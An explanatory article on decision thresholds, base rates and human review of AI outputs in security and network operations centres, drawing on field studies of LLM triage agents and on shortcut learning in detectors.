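# Human review of AI outputs and the setting of decision thresholds in network monitoring

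## How does a network event become an automated decision?

Network monitoring is the continuous recording and checking of activity on an organisation's computers and the links between them, to catch attacks and faults. Larger organisations usually split this work between two teams. A security operations centre (SOC) watches for attacks and responds to them, and a network operations centre (NOC) watches for faults, congestion and loss of service. Each team receives too much raw data to read unaided. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of large companies whose central log systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

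Software sorts network events first, scoring them, raising alerts and, increasingly, recommending or taking action. Many alerts still reach people. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that enterprises face more than 3,000 security alerts a day, and that many organisations leave nearly half of them uninvestigated.

An event passes through roughly the same steps in either kind of centre. A device records some traffic or activity. A detector reads the record and gives the event a numerical score for how unusual or how probably harmful it is. The operator, who configures the tool, chooses a threshold, and the tool raises an alert if the score reaches it. An analyst then triages the alert, which means examining it briefly and deciding whether to close it, investigate further or escalate it. The analyst reaches a verdict, such as benign, uncertain or malicious, which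 may lead to an action.

### A server contacts an unfamiliar address

Suppose a company's file server, which normally exchanges data with offices in two countries, opens a connection to an address in a third. The firewall records the source, destination, port and protocol. Servers make connections all day, and nothing in the record shows that this one is dangerous.

Elastic, which sells log-search and monitoring software, has a detection rule called *Network Traffic to Rare Destination Country* that covers roughly this case. A machine-learning job learns which countries normally appear in the network's traffic, and every 15 minutes the rule checks the last 30 minutes for departures from that pattern. An older version of the rule created an alert when a connection's anomaly score, which runs from 0 to 100, reached 75. Connections that scored lower stayed in the logs, where probably nobody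 would look at them.

The rule comes with a triage guide. The analyst checks which country the traffic involved and whether it has appeared before, which machine and accounts sent the traffic, whether the port and protocol make sense, and whether anyone has recently received a phishing email. Many harmless explanations are possible, such as a new partner abroad, an update from a foreign software vendor, a travelling employee, or a cloud provider that routes traffic through a distant data centre. If none of them fits and the evidence points to an intruder, the guide recommends isolating the machine, scanning it for malware and blocking traffic to and from that country.

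Elastic also notes that a new business link can trigger the alert, and that the model will stop treating the country as anomalous once the traffic becomes regular. The model adapts whether or not the traffic is harmless, so it would presumably also come to treat an attacker's channel as normal if the channel stayed open long enough.

### Failed calls rise in one region

Suppose that in one region of a telephone company's network, the share of call attempts that fail rises from its normal 0.5% to 4% within ten minutes. The NOC's tool may compare this with a fixed limit, such as 2%, or with the usual rate for that region at that hour. The second comparison is another example of anomaly detection. *A Framework for a Network Anomaly Detection Architecture* (Graf, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general design of this kind for detecting interruptions of internet service.

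Fault management has its own vocabulary for the chain. Davis, Farrel and colleagues (2026), in *Some Key Terms for Network Fault and Problem Management*, define an event as a change in a measured value at a distinct moment. If policy makes the event relevant, it is an occurrence; an occurrence that nobody wants is a fault; and an alert is an indication of a fault. An alarm signifies an undesirable state that requires corrective action. (They wrote for the network layer and below, so applying these terms to telephone calls stretches them a little.)

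They also warn about "flapping", where the failure share hovers around 2% and a naive tool repeatedly raises and clears the same alert. Enough of these alerts can overload the system that manages the network. Evaluating the value over time, for example by waiting until several readings in a row exceed the limit, reduces flapping.

An engineer who picks up the alert would check whether one switch or link accounts for the failures and whether a colleague changed a configuration that hour. The engineer might then reroute calls or undo the change. Unless a counter is broken, a rise in the failure share means customers are losing calls, and only the cause is unknown. In the security case, where a server contacts an unfamiliar country, it is not yet clear whether anything bad has happened. This difference affects how far evidence from one case applies to the other.

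### Three kinds of AI output

Scores can measure different things, and an anomaly score measures only how unusual an event is. In an example from Elastic, the software counted 179 records in a five-minute window where about 60 were typical. From past behaviour, the model calculated that the probability of such a count was about 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ if the system were behaving as usual. It then ranked that probability against those of earlier anomalies in the same job, which gave a score of 90.7. The probability is not the chance that the event is harmless, and the score does not mean a 90.7% chance of harm. Elastic explains elsewhere that values near 100 mark the biggest anomalies a particular job has recorded to date, so a score of 90 may mean different things on two networks.

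Elastic's interface labels any anomaly score of 75 or more "critical", but its rare-country rule raises an alert with a severity of "low" and a risk score of 21 out of 100. An event can be highly unusual for the network and still be likely to have a harmless cause, such as a business trip.

A classifier learns from labeled past events and estimates the probability that a new event is malicious. The estimate's reliability depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probability and outcome. Of the alerts scored 80%, about 80% should turn out to be real. It also depends on where the labels came from. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system named AACT, which imitates analysts' past actions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones. A classifier trained this way estimates what an analyst would have done, including analysts' habitual mistakes. *CORTEX* adds that purely statistical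 models can be brittle when new patterns appear.

The newest kind of output is prose generated by a large language model (LLM). An LLM agent can also call tools, for example to search logs, and choose its next search based on the last result. Banstola, Irving and colleagues built such an agent during 14 months of fieldwork in a university SOC (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). Given a ticket (the record of an alert awaiting a decision), the agent queries the log system, traces the internal address to a device and its owner, looks up external addresses in threat-intelligence services and drafts a report with a verdict, the supporting evidence and a recommendation. These are separate claims, so the evidence can be accurate when the verdict is wrong, and the recommendation can be excessive even when the verdict is sound.

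An agent may also attach a confidence figure to its verdict, which is easy to misread as a classifier's probability. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) describes AIDA, a system in which several LLM roles examine each alert in turn. In one case, the records contained seven successful mail logins to one account from one internal address within three minutes. The investigating role proposed that this was an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. A challenging role replied that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judging role correctly closed the alert as benign, with a confidence of 0.90. The same underlying model, working from the same records, had therefore reported high confidence in opposite answers. Unless someone has checked such figures against outcomes, they are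 best read as part of the model's written answer rather than as probabilities.

### Counting the errors

Each of these outputs can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless event that the system flags as harmful. A false negative is a harmful event that the system does not flag or judges harmless. Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report, and "flagged" means that AIDA escalated the alert to a person.

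| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 218 true positives | 12 false positives | 230 |
| Closed | 7 false negatives | 1,010 true negatives | 1,017 |
| Total | 225 | 1,022 | 1,247 |

Precision, the share of flagged events that are harmful, is 218 / 230, or 94.8%. Recall, the share of harmful events that the system flags, is 218 / 225, or 96.9%. Analysts can use precision to judge how often an escalated alert will be worth investigating, and the organisation can use recall to judge how much of an attack will reach a human reviewer.

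The two can come far apart. Tsegai and colleagues also tested a simpler approach that ran each investigation three times and took the majority answer. It escalated only 8.5% of the alerts, and by the same arithmetic about 97% of those were attacks, which is better precision than AIDA's. It also closed 54.2% of the attack alerts. Plain accuracy is a worse guide still, because a system that closed every alert unread would have been right 82% of the time on this sample. (Attacks made up 18% of these alerts; where they are rarer, precision falls even if the detector is equally good.)

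A detector can produce a false positive even when it works as designed. Tsegai and colleagues use the term "benign trigger" for an alert whose rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern, although the activity was legitimate in that environment. The alert about the travelling employee is an example. Precision and recall are defined the same way for faults, with real outages in place of attacks, but the figures above come only from security alerts.

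### Alerting, closing and acting

A threshold can govern three different steps in a monitoring tool, though people often speak of "the threshold" as if there were only one. An operator may choose a separate value, or even a separate kind of score, for each step.

In the case of the file server, an anomaly score of 75 might decide whether an alert exists at all. A classifier might then estimate the probability of an attack, and the operator might let the tool close the alert if that probability is below 2% and cut the server off from the network if it is above 98%. Between the two lies the review band, the range of scores in which a person decides. The NOC could do something similar with failed calls: raise an alert at 2%, clear it once the share has stayed below 1% for ten minutes, reroute traffic automatically at 10%. (All of these values except the 75 are invented for illustration.)

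Mistakes have different consequences at each step. If the alerting threshold is too high, an attack produces no alert for the analyst to review. If the tool closes alerts too readily, the attack does produce an alert, but it may receive no further review, so the attack can still go unnoticed. If the threshold for acting is too low, the tool takes a healthy server out of service. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish adjusting a detector's thresholds, which changes how many alerts it produces, from filtering existing alerts, which leaves the detector unchanged. A team that reports only a drop in alerts may have done either.

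Thresholds for closing and acting also determine how much a person oversees. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop or reverse it. Some sources use the terms differently. The security vendor Rapid7's page *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) in Cybersecurity* applies "in the loop" to any arrangement in which people validate alerts, approve responses, label training data or override the automation. One centre can use both arrangements, for instance by letting a tool close routine alerts under supervision while requiring an analyst to approve every isolation of a server. Banstola and colleagues' agent has less freedom than either arrangement would allow. Its tools can only read, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing, and the analyst closes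 the ticket.

### Who does the work, and who controls the settings

SOCs commonly divide analysts into tiers. Ndichu and colleagues describe three, with tier 1 doing initial triage, tier 2 investigating incidents, and tier 3 doing forensics and hunting for threats that triggered no alert. The university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied had 10 to 20 student analysts at any time, who worked 10 to 20 hours a week, mostly on tier 1 triage. It also had two full-time analysts and two managers. NOCs tend to be organized similarly, with technicians who watch for alarms around the clock and engineers who take over the harder faults.

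The analyst who receives an alert often did not choose the threshold that triggered it. Whoever administers the monitoring tools usually sets it, within limits that managers and the owners of the affected systems accept. In a small team, one person may do both jobs. The lecture notes *AI in the Security Operations Center* place the decision about which actions to automate before any incident. Their example is that isolating a machine in a student lab may be low risk, while isolating a hospital system may need senior approval.

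LLM agents make the division less clear still. At the university SOC, analysts could rewrite the agent's system prompt, which set the order of its searches, the layout of its report and the conditions for abandoning a line of inquiry. Of the 108 tickets that Banstola and colleagues examined, the agent used a prompt that an analyst had written in 55. An instruction about when to stop looking partly serves as a threshold, but it is written in words, so analysts can't plot it against recall or raise it from 75 to 80 as they could a numeric threshold.

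## Why are most alerts from an accurate detector false?

A detector can classify almost every event correctly and still raise mostly false alerts, because harmless events vastly outnumber harmful ones. In the AIDA test, where precision was 94.8%, attacks made up 18% of the alerts. On a live network, attacks are usually a tiny fraction of a percent of the events a detector examines, so even a low error rate on harmless events can produce more false alerts than there are attacks.

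*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduces the problem with a medical test. The test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

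### The calculation

The probability that an alert is real depends on the detector's recall (*r*), its false-positive rate (*f*) and the base rate (*b*). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that the detector flags, and the base rate is the share of all events that are harmful.

Out of *N* events, *bN* are harmful, and the detector flags *r* × *bN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and it flags *f* × (1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is the first group of alerts divided by all the alerts, and *N* cancels out:

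precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for working back from "how often do attacks cause alerts?" to "how often do alerts mean attacks?"

People also use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false, which is 1 minus precision. In the medical example, the rate is 1% in the first sense and 99% in the second, so it's worth checking which one a vendor or colleague means.

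### Twenty harmful records in a million

Axelsson applies the formula to an imaginary site with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write about 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, so 20 records in a million are harmful and the base rate is 0.002%. The table shows the results for this site.

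| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision at 100% recall | Precision at 70% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66.7% | 58.3% |

With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector classifies 99.9% of the records correctly, and 98% of its alerts are false.

Axelsson's figures agree with the table, except that his 1999 paper misprints the two-thirds precision in the bottom row as "0.66%" instead of 66%. He also switches partway through from single records to "events" of ten records each, which makes 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. His daily counts of false alarms are therefore a tenth of those above, but the ratio of harmful to harmless events is the same, so the precision doesn't change.

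The table also shows why Axelsson concludes that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit a detector's usefulness. Raising recall from 70% to 100% increases precision in the bottom row by about eight percentage points, whereas a tenfold increase in the false-positive rate reduces it by about fifty. In the journal version a year later, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he puts the required false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000 per event for a site like his. He had in mind a single security officer with other duties, who would probably lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships.

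Axelsson compared this standard with the published tests of the time. The anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detector (one that matches known attack patterns) in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA came close to meeting the standard, though on simulated traffic. Those results are too old to be a good guide to current products. Axelsson also thought that faster computers would produce more log data, and doubted that intrusions would grow at the same pace. This expectation about the base rate has probably held up better than the test results.

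Because harmful records are so rare, the absence of an alert looks more reassuring than it should. With 70% recall, the detector misses 6 of the 20 harmful records, yet more than 99.999% of the records that trigger no alert are harmless. That percentage is high mainly because nearly all records are harmless, with or without a detector.

### How far the assumptions hold

Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective, and the result depends most on the base rate. For example, if AIDA keeps its measured recall of 96.9% and its false-positive rate of 1.2% (12 of 1,022 harmless alerts) while only the share of attacks changes, its precision falls from 94.8% to about 45% when attacks make up 1% of the alerts, and to less than 1% when they make up 0.01%.

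The base rate can also change within a single network. If an active intruder left 200 harmful records in a day at Axelsson's site, a detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of about 17% that day, up from 2%. Operators can raise the base rate by narrowing what a rule covers. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) examines the detection rules at a commercial SOC. One rule detected attempts to reach the administrator pages of ColdFusion, a web server product, and most of its false positives involved machines that didn't run ColdFusion. Restricting the rule to machines that do would remove those alerts without missing any attack that could succeed.

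Counting events one at a time is a more doubtful assumption, since each intrusion in the example leaves ten records. Suppose the detector flags 70% of harmful records and 0.1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent. Suppose also that the monitoring tool sorts the records into groups of ten, with each intrusion in its own group. If one flagged record is enough for an alert, about 1% of the harmless groups trigger one, which makes roughly 1,000 false alerts a day against 2 real ones. If the tool requires two flagged records in a group, only four or five harmless groups a day trigger an alert, and both intrusions almost certainly still do. The same detector then has a precision of about 31%, compared with 1.4% when each record is judged singly.

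This calculation is too optimistic, because real mistakes tend to come in bursts from the same cause. Another rule that Teuwen and colleagues examined looks for the default label that programs written in the Go language attach to their web requests, since some malware uses it. Legitimate programs use it too, and a single program can set off an alert with every request, so waiting for a second match would hardly help. Combining the matches into one alert per machine would save the analyst time, but that alert would still be false.

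Waiting works better when repetition is itself suspicious. One rule at the same SOC detects failed lookups of the machine-generated domain names that the Zeus malware used. It raises an alert only after several such lookups, and at most once every two minutes. The rule caused almost no unnecessary work, and although nobody had updated it since 2014, it helped catch an infection by different malware that generated names in a similar way.

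In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined 14.4 million alerts that one network monitoring tool raised at a US supercomputing centre between December 2020 and July 2022. Only 1,114 of them, about 0.01%, belonged to successful attacks, and 1,101 of those came from a single attack on a misconfigured database server. The server set off 1,100 alerts within about four hours, while machines averaged 0.14 over a period of that length. With alerts grouped by machine, an analyst would have seen one very unusual server instead of a thousand separate notices.

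However, grouping alerts can lose information. The centre's tool merges the alerts from a network scan into one summary and drops the list of scanned machines, so Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only about half of the alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

A second signal can raise precision as much as grouping if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The second row of the table has 1,000 false and 20 real alerts. Suppose the SOC adds a tool that monitors the machines themselves and flags 90% of harmful activity and 1% of harmless activity. If the SOC requires both tools to agree, 18 real alerts and 10 false ones remain. Precision rises from 2% to 64%, but the SOC misses two harmful records that the first tool caught. If the second tool also flags half of the first tool's false alerts,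 500 false alerts remain and precision is only 3.5%. Tools often share mistakes. For example, both may flag an authorised security scan as an attack.

Axelsson's conclusion therefore applies to the whole process that produces an alert, more than to the detector alone. A false-positive rate of 0.1% per record is unworkable if every flagged record goes to a person, but may be tolerable if a later step removes most of the false alarms.

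### Correct alerts about harmless activity

The formula treats every false positive as a mistake by the detector, but analysts do not, according to *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). The University of Oxford researchers first surveyed 20 security practitioners, of whom 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and 2 disagreed. They then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs (five in the UK, one in Bulgaria and one in India). They coded the transcripts by template analysis, starting with a list of expected themes and revising it as new ones came up. Almost no new themes appeared after the thirteenth interview.

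The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst, who told the researchers, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This was his impression, and the researchers did not measure it. One survey respondent reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

The interviewees distinguished between false alarms, where the tool reports a security event that didn't happen, and benign triggers, where the rule correctly matches legitimate activity. One interviewee's tools kept reporting outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. These reports were accurate, since many of the monitored companies did run old versions. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most alerts that analysts call false positives are benign triggers. This may help explain why an earlier interview study found that SOC staff didn't regard false positives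 as a serious problem.

Some cases are hard to classify. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The rule matched exactly the text it was written to find, but the analyst who described the case blamed the rule for not accounting for context.

The researchers recruited a small sample through their institutional contacts, mostly in the UK and the security industry. Yang and colleagues later tested the idea on logs. With two of the centre's analysts, they attributed 49% of the 14.4 million alerts to benign triggers. This is a minimum, because they counted a trigger as benign only where the evidence was clear. The largest groups of benign alerts came from security tests that the centre had arranged with outside companies and from failures in its own logging. Another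 27% of all alerts were failed attack attempts, and 24% remained unexplained.

These categories change the meaning of precision. If only a successful attack counts as real, precision at the centre was about 0.01%; if failed attempts count too, it was at least 27%. The SOC that Teuwen and colleagues studied used the stricter definition, and reported 42 incidents in 390 days from about 30 million alerts, or one for every 700,000. (They included alerts from rules that the SOC had switched off for being too noisy, so its analysts saw fewer.)

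Because of benign triggers, a product's false-positive rate also depends on where the product is used. A rule about outdated Java may almost never fire in a vendor's laboratory but fire all day at a company that relies on old software.

### More alerts than people can read

Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts at the supercomputing centre, which left about 13,800 a day. The SOC had nine members, so each would have had to handle more than 1,500 a day.

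Survey figures are lower, probably because respondents count the alerts that reach their team rather than everything a tool writes to a log. *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026), from Crogl, which sells an AI platform for investigating alerts, reports an average of 4,330 alerts a day, of which 63% go uninvestigated. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 practitioners in North America for it. TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) describes a survey of 1,450 people by Vectra AI, which sells detection tools. Vectra reported 2,992 alerts a day, with 63% unaddressed. *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, from Prophet Security, which sells AI triage, reports that an average of 28% of alerts go uninvestigated.

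All three companies benefit if the backlog looks large, and each worded its question differently. Their results range from 28% to 63%, which is a reason not to rely on any single figure, but all the figures suggest that many alerts go unread.

Unread alerts reduce recall. If a detector catches 70% of attacks and analysts read 37% of its alerts at random, they see only about 26% of the attacks. Teams presumably do better by reading the most worrying alerts first. Even so, 60% of Prophet's respondents said an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter.

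### What an analyst can infer from one alert

A vendor may advertise a detector as 99.9% accurate. That figure is the share of all events in some test that the detector classified correctly, and most of those events were probably harmless. The probability that an alert is real is the detector's precision on the analyst's network. The vendor can't know that without knowing how common attacks are on that network and how much legitimate activity resembles them.

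The same applies in a NOC, although the field measurements above come only from security. A direct measurement, such as a rise in failed calls, usually indicates a real problem. Fault prediction is closer to Axelsson's case. If 2 of 10,000 links are about to fail and the tool wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones, it produces about 100 false warnings for at most 2 real ones.

A monitoring team can estimate precision from its own history. If analysts investigated the last 200 alerts from a rule and confirmed 4 attacks, the next alert has roughly a 2% chance of being an attack before anyone looks at the details. The estimate is rough because it rests on only four attacks, and it will be too low if analysts mistakenly dismissed any real ones. A 2% chance may still justify ten minutes of an analyst's time if a missed attack would be expensive enough.

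## What does an analyst add to an AI output?

An investigation should either lower the probability that an alert is real to near zero or raise it well above its starting point. LLM agents can now do much of the searching. The analyst still has to supply knowledge that no tool has recorded and judge whether the evidence supports the proposed verdict and action.

The most detailed evidence of what analysts add comes from the university SOC where Banstola and colleagues built their agent. In the last four months of their fieldwork, they let experienced analysts use it on live alerts. They compared the agent's draft with the analyst's filed report for 108 tickets dated between 29 April and 31 July 2026. Six analysts took part, but three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

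### What survived of the agent's drafts

Analysts used the agent's text, whole or in part, in 98 of the 108 closing reports (91%). They kept its verdict in 72 (67%) and its recommended action in 74 (69%). In the 34 reports where they deleted the recommended action, they filed the ticket as needing none. They kept nearly as much of the agent's text in those reports as in the rest, so they were rejecting its conclusion but keeping its investigation.

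The 91% is a generous count, because the 98 reports that "used" the agent's text include seven that analysts had heavily rewritten. The researchers also scored how closely the words of each report matched the draft. Those seven had a median score of about 60%, and even a report written from scratch scored about 50%, because it named the same addresses and machines. Fifty-nine reports scored at least 95%, and 28 scored below 75%.

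The published counts are enough to work out what happened to each kind of verdict:

| Agent's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to a less serious one, and accepted all 38 benign verdicts. The results are therefore much better evidence that analysts correct an agent's false positives than that they catch attacks it has missed. There may have been no attacks among the benign tickets, but even if a recheck of them all had found none, 38 tickets would be too few to rule out a miss rate of nearly 8% (at 95% confidence, treating the tickets as a random sample).

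### Good drafts or deference?

High reuse may mean that the drafts were good, or that analysts deferred to them. Banstola and colleagues could not tell which, because nobody independent checked whether the verdicts were right. The analysts saw the agent's draft before filing their own verdict, so their agreement wasn't independent. They also chose which tickets to give the agent, and may have kept the unusual ones for themselves. To reduce the risk of missed mistakes, managers gave access only to analysts they considered experienced, all with at least six months in the SOC, and beginners might have checked the drafts less well.

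Some of the analysts' behavior looks like real checking. They overruled a third of the verdicts, and on six tickets they demanded the raw evidence behind a claim. Other details could fit deference. On 91 tickets the analyst sent the agent no message after the opening request. Analysts closed half the tickets within 11.5 minutes of loading. That time includes the agent's own run and any interruptions, so they can't have repeated many of its searches. Late in the study, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", the researchers' name for the agent.

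The three heaviest users believed that the agent saved them time. The researchers put the saving at 30% to 50%, based on the analysts' recollection of how long manual work took. One analyst said the agent freed time for deeper analysis, so review may have become better as well as faster, but the researchers did not measure how the analysts used the saved time. They found the analysts' caution reassuring, but noted that the agent had no official approval and that people used it at their own risk, so trust might grow once management endorsed it.

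*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study with 25 people across the full range of SOC roles, also identifies over-reliance on LLMs as a central concern. The worry is that people will miss attacks because they trust a model, whereas SOC staff have traditionally complained about false positives. Experiments with deliberately wrong AI verdicts test this more directly than a field study can.

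### What analysts ask language models for

Analysts who can ask a language model anything seldom ask it whether something is malicious. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries were about commands, typically asking what a command does. Another 22% asked the model to write or improve text such as an incident description, and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns. Only about 4% of all queries asked whether something was malicious. Of the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked this, and all of those came from seven analysts.

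Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts prefer evidence they can interpret themselves, and recommend that tools show evidence without a label by default. Another possible explanation is that the model could explain a command but usually lacked the information to judge an alert, which analysts presumably realised. It had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and analysts were not free to paste confidential data into it. Analysts may ask for more verdicts from an agent that can search the logs.

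An explanation can also influence an analyst's verdict, even when the analyst asked only what a command does. The researchers noticed that GPT-4's answers about commands often inferred the command's purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour. An analyst who reads that a command "is trying to login" without a password has nearly been told that it is suspicious. The researchers studied the questions and did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether these answers were right or led to better decisions. Usage was also very uneven, with one analyst making about 600 of the queries.

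### Five questions about one alert

To interpret an alert, an analyst asks what the tool measured, what harmless activity would explain it, which other source could confirm that explanation or rule it out, what the affected machine does, and what the proposed action would break. It helps to take these questions in order, because a mistake about the measurement makes every later answer unreliable.

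That happened with one of the tickets that Banstola and colleagues examined. A Windows machine had made an encrypted request to a public service that returns the caller's internet address. The service is harmless, but infostealers (malware that collects passwords and other private data) use such services to report a victim's address. The agent classified the activity as malicious, and the analyst classified it as benign. The researchers considered this the only clear error by the agent among the seven tickets with such an outright conflict.

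The tool had measured one encrypted connection. The alert's reference section linked to a page about an infostealer on VirusTotal, a service that collects reports on suspicious files. The page identified the malware by its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. The link was there only to document the rule, but the agent treated the hash as if it belonged to a file on the machine. It looked up the hash, named the malware in its draft and wrote that the traffic matched the malware's behaviour.

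The connection could be harmless, since remote-access software, games and VPN programs may all need to know their public address. Records of the programs running on the machine might show which one opened the connection, which could help to distinguish these from an infostealer. The agent's own draft reported no matching records. That would count against malware only if the machine normally kept such records, because a search would also find nothing on a machine without the software to record them. In either case, no evidence connected the infostealer to this machine.

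The paper doesn't say what the machine was used for, so the last two questions need an assumption. If it was a student's laptop, an infostealer would expose mainly one person's accounts, and isolating the laptop would inconvenience one student. If it was a payroll computer, a missed attack and a needless isolation would both be worse, because stolen passwords could do far more damage and isolating the computer on payday might delay everyone's wages. With evidence this weak, an analyst might start with a step that disrupts nothing, such as asking the user what they had installed.

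The other six conflicts were judgement calls, and five of them turned on how much a clean reputation should count against a signature match. In four of the five, the firewall had already dropped incoming traffic that matched signatures for command and control, the channel through which attackers direct compromised machines. The traffic came from addresses at large cloud providers that no reputation service had flagged. The agent called it malicious. The analysts called it benign, since the firewall had stopped it. They may have disagreed less about the facts than about the label: a blocked attack is hostile but may need no response, and a single verdict can't express both. (A clean reputation is also weak evidence for a cloud address, which may have had a different user last week.)

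These are all security cases, but a NOC engineer could ask the same questions about the rise in failed calls. Counts from a neighbouring switch, or complaints from customers, would help confirm that calls were really failing rather than the counter being faulty. The engineer would also want to know whether the affected switch carries emergency calls, and whether the alternative route has room for the extra traffic. If it doesn't, rerouting could spread the failure to a second region.

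### Knowledge that no tool has recorded

An agent may lack a fact that every analyst at the site knows. Of the 26 "uncertain" alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one signature, which matched the default domain names of Cloudflare's tunnel service. This service makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. An alert about a tunnel is reasonable because an intruder could use one to keep access to the network. At a university, however, students run their own devices, and it is normal for a student to set up a tunnel. The agent had no tool that could show how common this was.

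The missing fact was a base rate, and Banstola and colleagues attribute the agent's hedging to a missing prior rather than faulty reasoning. If an analyst had written the base rate into the system prompt, the agent would probably have hedged less. But an agent that treats tunnels as normal may close an alert about an intruder's tunnel as readily as one about a student's, and so may an analyst who has seen the same harmless alert 14 times. The base rate is most useful combined with the question about the asset, because a tunnel that is ordinary from a laptop in a student residence would need an explanation if it came from the payroll server.

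Sometimes the record exists but the agent can't find it. On 12 of the 108 tickets, the agent's searches for the device, the user or the content of the traffic returned nothing, and the analyst added the missing information by hand.

Software can help an analyst decide which records to check. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns from past investigations which information analysts consulted for each kind of alert, and suggests the same information for new alerts. The paper draws on earlier research that divides context into five types: the characteristics of the machine or user, its activity, its location, the timing, and its relations to other events and machines. All five help to explain an alert, but none covers what a response would break, so an analyst must find that out separately.

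The researchers had no suitable records of real investigations, so they trained simulated analysts on two public datasets of network attacks. Each simulated analyst requested groups of features, such as packet counts or payload information, and then classified the event. The assistant learned to imitate these requests. When it advised the same simulated analysts on new events, their F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on the other. In a separate test, 13 people who were not security analysts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and 24% faster with a single round of suggestions. The interface showed them evidence for and against each class of event without recommending one.

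Those results suggest that guidance on where to look can help a beginner. Experienced analysts would probably gain less because they already know more about this, but the study included none. Such an assistant also chooses only among data that the tools already collect. It could have suggested looking up the owner of the machine with the tunnel, but it could not have told the analyst that students often run tunnels.

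### Models that learned the wrong feature

A detector can give a confident score for a reason that has nothing to do with attacks. Machine-learning models learn whatever separates the examples in their training data, which may be an accident of how the data was recorded. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut works as well on test data from the same source as on the training data, so good test results don't reveal it.

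In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) found several shortcuts in published network-security models. Their tool, Trustee, trains a decision tree to reproduce a model's decisions. It measures how often the two agree, then cuts the tree down to the few branches that account for most decisions. A person who knows network protocols can read those branches and judge whether they make sense.

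One neural network distinguished VPN traffic from other traffic with reported precision and recall of about 99.9% or better. A decision tree that looked at just three bytes of each sample, the most important being byte 49, reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test data. Samples of ordinary traffic in the dataset began with an Ethernet header, which about 90% of the VPN samples lacked. Byte 49 therefore gave the protocol in those VPN samples but was part of a network card's address in ordinary ones.

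The researchers then altered those three bytes in the VPN samples, and the model did just as well because it had other shortcuts. Its F1 score fell, from 0.955 to 0.398, only when they altered the first 128 of the 784 bytes. A simple tree used to explain a model may therefore agree with it on every test case and still show only one of the ways the model reaches its answers.

A second model detected Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. It had a perfect score, although the test data contained as few as three Heartbleed samples. In all the recorded attacks, the connection stayed open between messages, which made the intervals unusually long. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed each connection once the server had leaked data, and the model missed all of them.

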